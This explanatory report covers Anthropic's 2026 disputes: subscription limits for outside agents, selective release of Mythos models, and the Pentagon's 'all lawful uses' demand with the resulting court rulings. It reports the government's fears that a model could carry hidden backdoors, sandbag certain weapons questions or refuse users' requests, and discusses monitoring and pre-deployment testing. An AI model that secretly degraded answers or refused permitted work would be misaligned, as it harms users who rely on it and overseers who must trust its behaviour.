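Cost was probably a stronger reason. In April Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, a popular agent that can run unattended all day, under its subscriptions. A day of such use could consume $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, according to The Next Web (2026), while the top subscription cost $200 a month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and got closer to eightyfold.

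Scarcity explains why Anthropic wanted to limit heavy use, but it could have applied the same cap to every tool. By singling out outside tools, it also gave Claude Code a price advantage over its competitors. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic was giving priority to customers using its own products, much as Microsoft gives its own applications first claim on new GPUs. Outside tools could still run on paid API access, so Anthropic favoured its own tool on price but did not refuse to supply the others.

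The restriction pushed some customers towards a rival. OpenCode's creator quickly announced that he would work with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. Google, by contrast, imposed its own restrictions within days, according to Garry's List.

Anthropic partly relented in May, when it gave subscribers a separate credit for outside agents, VentureBeat reported. According to its *Legal and compliance* page, Anthropic still bars developers from routing their users' requests through subscription accounts and reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

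### Who gets Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers found them. In June it released the successor, Mythos 5, in the same way. The public got Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with much stronger safeguards.

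The security argument is that defenders need time with a model before attackers get it. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find many, write repairs and wait for users to install them. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker may exploit a flaw before it is repaired. Giving the makers of widely used software access a few weeks early can protect millions of people outside the programme, provided that they install the updates.

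The objection is that a private company then decides who can defend themselves with the best tool. Anthropic's partners in the programme include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already have large security teams and also sell computing power to Anthropic. Their customers benefit from the repairs. A small firm that makes software for hospital pumps, for example, gets no help unless Anthropic selects it or a partner examines its code.

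Fable 5 only partly fills that gap. Anthropic set the model's classifiers to block ambiguous requests, such as searching for vulnerabilities, even though defenders make them too. It tightened the classifiers again after the government's order in June, and acknowledges that they now block more harmless coding work. The hospital-pump firm would often have to make do with Opus 4.8, while a competitor in the programme could use Mythos.

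The government also helps decide who gets the model. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations, while the others and foreign partners had to wait.

Anthropic objected to the June order because it did not come from a transparent and fair process set out in law. Critics could reasonably ask for something similar from Anthropic, such as published criteria for joining Glasswing and a way to appeal. Neither would require Anthropic to release the model to everyone.

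The case for selective release also weakens as other models catch up. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities that led to the order against Fable 5. Those vulnerabilities were simple, so the test does not show that Kimi matches Mythos. But once another developer offers comparable abilities without restrictions, withholding Mythos from defenders outside the programme no longer protects anyone.

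### How quickly a customer can change models

A program usually specifies a model by name, so an engineer can switch to another model from the same developer by changing one line. The error message in Willison's log included the name of a model to try instead. Switching to another developer takes more work because the format of requests may differ, but many coding tools already handle the differences and offer a menu of models. In 2026 some programmers were running models from Anthropic's rivals in Claude Code to save money, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*.

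Getting equally good results from a replacement model is harder. Companies tailor their instructions to one model, and those instructions may work less well with another, so they have to test their product again after switching. When xAI's engineers lost access to Claude, Wu told them to expect a drop in productivity, even though xAI builds its own models.

Most of this evidence comes from coding, where switching models is unusually easy because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. A bank that has spent months checking how one model handles loan applications could not safely replace it in an afternoon. How long the switch takes depends more on the bank's own checks and its regulator than on how many developers are willing to sell to it.

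A company that quickly replaces a withdrawn model can keep losing money afterwards. Suppose a coding tool that earns $100,000 a day goes offline for one day while its engineers change models, losing $100,000. If the substitute is worse and a tenth of the tool's customers stay away for the next 50 days, the tool loses another $500,000.

A long notice period reduces both losses. Cursor had 76 days to compare substitutes while OpenAI's models were still running, but Windsurf had less than a week.

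## What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic, and what each side could do

The US military runs Claude on networks that Anthropic cannot reach, so Anthropic could not cut off the military's access as it had cut off Windsurf's. Anthropic could rely only on a contract that ruled out certain uses. In the winter of 2025–26 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop those limits. Anthropic refused, and the government banned Claude from federal agencies and from its contractors' military work.

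The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government did not dispute most of the facts in the order but drew very different conclusions from them. A month later, an appeals court upheld a parallel measure against the company, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

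### How Claude reached the military's networks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that Anthropic supplied through other companies' platforms. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Claude Gov handles classified material that the ordinary versions may refuse.

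MeriTalk reported that Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its main negotiator with Anthropic, acknowledged that relying on a single supplier for those networks had been a challenge at first. The Pentagon had no quick replacement for Claude until it had other models on them.

After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. In June 2025 the government approved Claude for its most sensitive unclassified data. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Techdirt.

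Anthropic's usage policy applied throughout. The military's version allowed much that ordinary customers may not do, including offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting software select and attack human targets without a person deciding. Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to these limits when it started using Claude Gov.

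### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In September 2025 Anthropic began negotiating with the Pentagon to offer Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military and its contractors use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

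On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The order made a compromise harder, because special terms for Anthropic would be an exception to a policy that covered all suppliers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill American service members or civilians. His main argument on surveillance was that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of separate records, too many for its staff to read, and a model could combine them into a profile of each person without anyone breaking the law.

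A developer is well placed to make Amodei's argument about weapons because it knows how its model fails, though the argument would weaken as Claude became more reliable. His argument about surveillance would grow stronger with better models, but Anthropic has no special authority to decide what Americans' privacy laws should be. The Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should fill any gap in the law.

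The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Amodei said he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. Anthropic could therefore argue that the Pentagon would lose nothing by accepting the limits, and the Pentagon could reply that Anthropic would lose nothing by dropping limits that never applied.

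The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was probably about who would settle doubtful cases. For example, software might pick targets and give an officer ten seconds to object before it fires. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could argue that this was lethal autonomous warfare and that the contract prohibited it, while under the Pentagon's terms only the government's lawyers, Congress and the courts would have a say.

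### From the ultimatum to the ban

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Lin described these private talks as consistently respectful. Relations were worse in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

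On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting under oath, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. According to Heck, he did not suggest that Anthropic's models were unsafe or that anyone had compromised them.

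Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits. That 1950 law lets the government order companies to supply what national defence requires.

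Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time.

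A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, effective immediately. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published that day, that it had not yet heard directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks.

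The paperwork came afterwards, with Michael completing a four-page risk assessment on 2 March and Hegseth signing the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here", although his assessment two days earlier had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

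On 5 March, according to Lin (6 March in Anthropic's brief), the Pentagon ordered all its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using them in defence work. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models during the transition at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the government permitted.

### The government's measures and their reach

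The government had several ways to put pressure on Anthropic, and they differed mainly in how many other organisations they affected.

| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Whose dealings it covered | Did the government use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Loss of up to $200 million over two years | The Pentagon's own | Yes |
| Defense Production Act order | Having to supply Claude without its limits | The Pentagon's own | No, only threatened |
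| Supply chain risk designation | Exclusion from military procurement | The Pentagon's, and contractors' in their defence work | Yes, on 3 March |
| President's order | Loss of all federal customers | Every agency's | Yes, on 27 February |
| Hegseth's bar on contractors | Loss of any customer, supplier or partner that works with the military | Contractors', in all their business | Announced on 27 February |

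Anthropic never contested the Pentagon's right to end the contract. Federal procurement rules let an agency terminate a contract when that is in the government's interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. Termination would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year on average.

A supply chain risk designation excludes a supplier from certain national security procurement. Hegseth issued two, under separate laws. The first law covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The second covers a wider range of software and information technology. A designation under it can also lead a council of federal agencies to consider excluding the supplier from the whole government.

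The designation extends to companies that build Claude into what they sell the Pentagon. It blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported, but it does not by itself stop them from using Claude for other customers.

According to Anthropic's brief, Congress's main examples of the danger when it passed the second law in 2018 were the Russian security company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in a March opinion that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

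The president's order applied to agencies whether or not they handled military secrets. The March opinion gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which the order would cover even if the agency wanted to use Claude to design its website.

Hegseth's bar on contractors went furthest. Under it, a company that used Claude to run a customer-service chatbot could not also be a defence contractor. Read literally, the bar also covered Anthropic's own suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and rent Anthropic much of the computing power that runs Claude. Amazon and Google also each own at least a tenth of Anthropic. If the three companies had obeyed the bar, Anthropic could have lost the computing power it needed to serve even customers with no connection to the government.

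The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose this bar, and asked the court to assume that he had not meant it. But he had not withdrawn it by late August. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A contractor that earned far more from the military than it saved by using Claude would have had good reason to comply without first getting legal advice.

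### Treating Anthropic as essential and as a danger

In the same meeting, Hegseth threatened both an order under the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to the military, and the designation, which treated it as unsafe for the military to have. Lin took this as evidence that Hegseth did not really fear sabotage.

The two threats can be partly reconciled. An army that depends on one company for ammunition may find that company's conditions intolerable because it needs the ammunition. It would then want either to force the company to drop the conditions or to find another supplier. This fits Hegseth's public complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations.

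But it does not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The law that Lin considered defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. If the Pentagon suspected Anthropic of planning to poison its models, it would be strange to force the company to keep supplying them.

The six-month transition raises the same difficulty. In the post accusing Anthropic of betrayal, Hegseth also directed it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The government had a sensible reason for the delay, since removing a tool during active military operations could endanger people. But the second law normally requires Hegseth to give a company notice and 30 days to respond before designating it, and he had invoked an emergency exception to that requirement. It is hard to see why the military could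 accept the risk for six months but not for the 30 days Anthropic would have had to respond.

The threats would also have opposite consequences for Anthropic. A production order would have removed its limits but kept its government business, while the designation would end that business and leave the limits in place. By making both threats at once, Hegseth revealed that the Pentagon had not decided whether it could manage without Claude, which may have encouraged Anthropic to hold out.

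A target also has no reason to yield if it will be punished anyway. In court, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract let the Pentagon do. Lin concluded that, by this reasoning, signing on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the designation. But a signature would probably have satisfied the Pentagon, as Michael's email of 4 March suggests, and the lawyers probably developed the argument later to defend the designation.

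Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain by money alone. It later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, many times what the contract was worth. It told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created the company. If that is sincere, the bargaining model still applies, but using it means assigning a value to something that Anthropic's leaders considered non-negotiable.

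### What Anthropic could do once the military had a model

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov keeps only some of this protection. It has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change the model's answers.

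Before the military uses a new Claude model, cloud companies and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to questions and requests but does not run or supervise these tests. Once the Pentagon has approved a model, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users ask it. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot send it updates as it could with ordinary software. Any change requires a newly trained model, which has to pass the same tests.

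These facts come from sworn statements by Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government offered no contrary evidence and stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Lin treated the facts as undisputed.

Anthropic therefore had far less control over the Pentagon than Microsoft had over Israel's Unit 8200, whose cloud storage Microsoft could switch off. Anthropic's two limits worked only as long as the military chose to honour them. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have stopped it and would probably not have known unless someone told a journalist.

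The contractual restrictions still had some value. Large organisations generally follow their contracts, and a Pentagon lawyer who saw that the contract prohibited a planned use might well have blocked it. If the restrictions had been worthless, the Pentagon would have had little reason to fight so hard to remove them.

Anthropic's remaining power came from what it did before delivering a model. It could decline to supply its next one, which could matter a great deal because AI models improve quickly. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company.

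Amodei did not threaten to use this power during the negotiations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's terms. Anthropic was refusing to sell on new conditions, not threatening to withdraw a service the customer already had.

Anthropic could also shape a model's behaviour in training. It acknowledged in its brief that it could influence the military's use of its models only before deployment, which is when a developer decides which requests a model will refuse. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it and its partners to fix the problem. Lin found nothing to suggest that the refusals were malicious or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

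The appeals court gave such refusals more weight. Its majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On this view, the motive matters less, because a user who needs an answer during an emergency is no better off if the refusal was accidental.

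### The objection to a supplier with a veto

Michael's central complaint was that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto". He wrote in his memo that it had asked for a role in approving military decisions. In a later declaration, he traced this to a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits.

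The worry is reasonable. Suppose that missiles are approaching a ship and its commander wants software to choose and strike the launch crews by itself. If the contract prohibits this, the commander has to telephone a company in San Francisco while the missiles are in the air. The company's executives answer to shareholders and have no responsibility for the crew. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of such an important system reserves control over lawful military uses. (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.)

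Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a role in approving operations and had no technical means of vetoing them. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction beyond its usage policy. The phone call was also a kind of concession, because without it the contract would have prohibited the use.

This addresses the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but not all of the commander's concern. Even if Anthropic cannot switch Claude off, a contract can stop an operation if the people running it take the contract seriously. Anthropic's better reply is that the Pentagon should not put Claude in that position. Anthropic had warned that Claude was unfit for autonomous killing, and the Pentagon was free to use another company's model for that task.

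### The objection that models are opaque

Nobody can be sure from a large AI model's weights how it will behave in every situation. In his memo, Michael warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

After Anthropic explained how the military's models work, the government dropped its claim about interference during operations. At a hearing in July, it argued instead that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products beforehand, according to Lawfare. For instance, a model might deliberately give poor answers to questions about certain weapons without refusing to answer.

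Anthropic pointed to the tests that every new model must pass before the military uses it. It also argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and then subverted the model, instead of objecting in public.

Testing protects well against crude restrictions, because a tester who asks the model to do a prohibited task will see it refuse. It protects less well against a subtle change that appears only in circumstances the testers did not think of. Anthropic's argument about saboteurs is also inconclusive, because a company can object openly and still cheat after it loses the dispute. But the government offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a subtle change, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering.

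The larger problem for the Pentagon is that the objection about opacity applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and the military would have to trust a replacement's developer in the same way. Opacity can justify excluding Anthropic in particular only if there is a separate reason to distrust it.

Two of the three appeals judges who heard the case in May, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Katsas told the lawyers to set aside the talk of a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have a model it could not predict.

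### Why the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic

Michael wrote, as his most specific reason, that during active fighting Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract clearly allowed. He later explained that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had made a comment to a company that supplies software for military operations.

This would worry any customer, particularly one at war. But the record does not show what the executive asked. The executive might have been raising a moral objection or asking whether Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to how the military had used its tools, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use. The executive's question is weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage the military, but better evidence that Anthropic and the Pentagon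 might argue again.

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A company that reserves the right to set two limits today could add a third next year, perhaps while negotiating over a new model that the military badly wants. Anthropic had moved the other way during the talks, giving up most of its restrictions. But it had no obligation to keep loosening them, and a contract could fix the limits only while it lasted.

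Michael also complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity and had become more hostile in the press. Anthropic could answer that Hegseth had also aired the dispute publicly. On 27 February, Amodei had sent his staff an angry memo accusing OpenAI and the Pentagon of "straight up lies" about their new agreement. The government cited the memo in court, but the memo did not leak until 4 March, so it cannot have been a reason for the designation on 3 March. Amodei apologised for the memo's tone in Anthropic's statement on the transition.

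The two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished Anthropic for making its disagreements public. A customer may well prefer a supplier that keeps disagreements private, but whether the government may punish a company for airing them is a separate question.

### Whether ending the contract would have been enough

The Justice Department told the appeals court that Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, let alone one on terms that did not suit the Pentagon, according to MLex's *Anthropic won't be irreparably harmed by risk designation, US government says* (2026). Anthropic agreed, but argued that the Pentagon could have solved its problem by cancelling the contract, declining to sign new ones or asking other contractors to stop supplying Claude. If that was not enough, it said, Hegseth could have limited the risk designation to projects involving autonomous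 weapons or surveillance.

The government's best reply was that cancelling its own $200 million contract would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This was a real problem because the military got Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and several contractors had built Claude into their own products. Cancelling the contract would have left Claude in place there. But Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could handle it.

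Even if they could not, the subcontractor problem would justify only the designation. The Pentagon could get Claude off the military's networks without controlling what the National Endowment for the Arts used for its website or which chatbot a defence contractor offered its civilian customers.

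## How courts, rival suppliers and agencies responded to the ban on Anthropic

Anthropic challenged the ban in two federal courts on 9 March 2026, ten days after President Trump announced it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court within three weeks and ruled for the company in August. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude, provisionally in April and then by two votes to one in September. Both rulings can stand because the courts reviewed different measures.

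### Why there are two cases

Hegseth made one designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the other under section 4713 of title 41. Anthropic could challenge the first in an ordinary trial court, and did so along with the president's order and Hegseth's bar on contractors. By law, challenges to the second must go directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court may hear them. Lin therefore had no power to lift the whole ban.

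The laws are similar but not identical. The wording of the second law comes from the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
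| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Ordinary federal trial courts | The D.C. Circuit only |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The government had rarely used section 4713, and the Yale Journal on Regulation pointed out that the Pentagon used it instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

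### Lin's injunction and judgment

In March, Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the Northern District of California suspended the president's order, the bar on contractors and the section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Even if the government really feared sabotage, it had less need to hurry because the section 4713 designation was still keeping Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

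At a hearing on 30 July, Lin called the government's position "really troubling" and said the record had "gotten worse for the government", according to Fortune (2026). She issued her judgment on 27 August without a trial because the two sides disagreed about few of the facts.

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The ban came the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his post, and the Pentagon complained in its own risk memo of the company's hostility in the press. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this, because Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years while the government praised its work and gave it security clearances.

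She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before acting, since the company could have shown within days that it had no access to the models in use.

The designation also failed to meet the requirements of the statute and the Pentagon's own rules. Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon said a reorganisation had moved this work to his office, but it had not changed the rules. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not mention any.

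Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown this clearly enough. It also lost against agencies that had done nothing to carry out the order, such as the Social Security Administration. It lost one claim against other agencies, including NASA, that had taken only interim steps. Lin set the designation aside and decided that Anthropic should have a permanent injunction, though agencies may still end their contracts with the company by lawful means.

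### The D.C. Circuit's two decisions

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. Three judges refused on 8 April, with no recorded dissent. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and left them for later. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could never recover, but thought it worse to make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor" during a war.

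The D.C. Circuit's order probably overstated the burden on the military. Lin's injunction had suspended the other designation two weeks earlier without requiring the Pentagon to buy anything. If the D.C. Circuit had done the same, the Pentagon could still have cancelled its own contract. Removing Claude from contractors' products would have been harder, because the Pentagon would have had to follow ordinary procurement rules.

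Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon had responded by 4 June, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation stayed in place, and the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first.

Fifteen briefs from outsiders supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and others from former military leaders and judges. Thayer wrote the one outside brief that supported the Pentagon, but agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review.

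The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk covered by the law. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had blocked some government requests, and on a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. That dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

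Anthropic's published safety methods counted against it. Katsas described how the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic presents this training as a way to make Claude safer, but a general could reasonably wonder whether a model with such principles will refuse an order.

Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its support of AI regulation.

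Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Bloomberg Government reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and seen no evidence of maliciousness.

### Where the two courts disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the courts reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed three together, including an order to every federal agency and a bar that reached contractors' civilian business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. If the military refuses to buy a product, that looks like a customer's choice, but forbidding a contractor to run an unrelated chatbot on it looks much more like punishment.

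Just Security similarly argued that courts have strong reasons to defer to a military judgment that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive work, but that the case is different if the Pentagon used the designation to punish advocacy.

The laws' different definitions explain some of the remaining differences between the rulings. Lin found that nothing Anthropic had done made it an "adversary", a word that section 4713 does not use. Section 4713 says "any person" instead, but that only widens the group of people who might cause harm, and both laws list hostile acts such as sabotage. It is harder to determine what "otherwise manipulate" adds. Anthropic argues that it covers only hostile acts, like those listed before it. The majority accepted a finding of risk based partly on restrictions that Anthropic had disclosed.

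If a disclosed restriction can count as manipulation, the Pentagon could call a company a supply chain risk for selling the army drones that cannot fly above 400 feet, even if the manual states the limit. The government could answer that it would still have to show that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. That requirement is a real safeguard only if courts examine the finding closely, as Lin did and the D.C. Circuit was much less inclined to do.

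The courts also disagreed about the facts surrounding the overseas operation. Katsas described a dispute about what the contract permitted, whereas Lin found only an executive's comment and Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection. Lin's account deserves more weight because it is more specific and the government did not contest Amodei's assurance. The Pentagon may still have been sincerely uncertain, since an assurance about one operation did not establish whether Anthropic would object to later ones.

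Katsas and Lin were partly answering different questions about free speech. Katsas's summary of his ruling concerns Anthropic's support for regulating AI, which the company had expressed for years without losing its government work. Lin focused on its public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. That criticism came much closer in time to the ban, and the Pentagon's memo specifically mentioned it. Evidence that the Pentagon tolerated Anthropic's support for regulation does little to show that it tolerated this criticism.

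Katsas and Lin disagreed most directly about notice. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received a notice on 4 March but received the determination behind it only on 19 March, after it had sued. Katsas accepted that Anthropic could be given a chance to respond after the government acted. Lin held that the government needed a particular reason for urgency to act first, and that it had not shown one.

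Her reasoning relied heavily on the D.C. Circuit's own August decision that the government should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". It is uncomfortable that a Chinese company was entitled to a hearing in advance when an American one was not, but section 4713 expressly allows the Pentagon to delay notice in an emergency, and the military was fighting at the time. The court also left Hesai on the list while the government corrected its procedure, so a similar ruling might have gained Anthropic little more than a delay.

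### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's judgment. Anthropic warned that American companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

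Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. This objection is strongest for words like "manipulate", which can mean ordinary handling or underhand control, because a dictionary cannot show which Congress meant.

The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the court is willing to overrule its own panels on this kind of question.

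### How quickly agencies and contractors dropped Claude

Many agencies acted within hours of Trump's post on Friday 27 February. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a pending request to authorise a Claude model.

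Other agencies followed in the next week. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor. The Treasury had taken Anthropic's models off its systems by the end of the week. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause any agency-funded work that used the company's AI.

These dates show how fast an agency can switch Claude off, but replacing it is much harder. On 2 March, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services was asking its staff to find out what depended on Claude and what they could use instead. An office that mostly used Claude as a chatbot could presumably switch to another the same day, but a team that had written software around Claude would have had to adapt and retest it. The record does not show how much work agencies lost in the meantime.

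Lin's injunction ended the agencies' duty to comply after 27 days, though it did not require any of them to come back.

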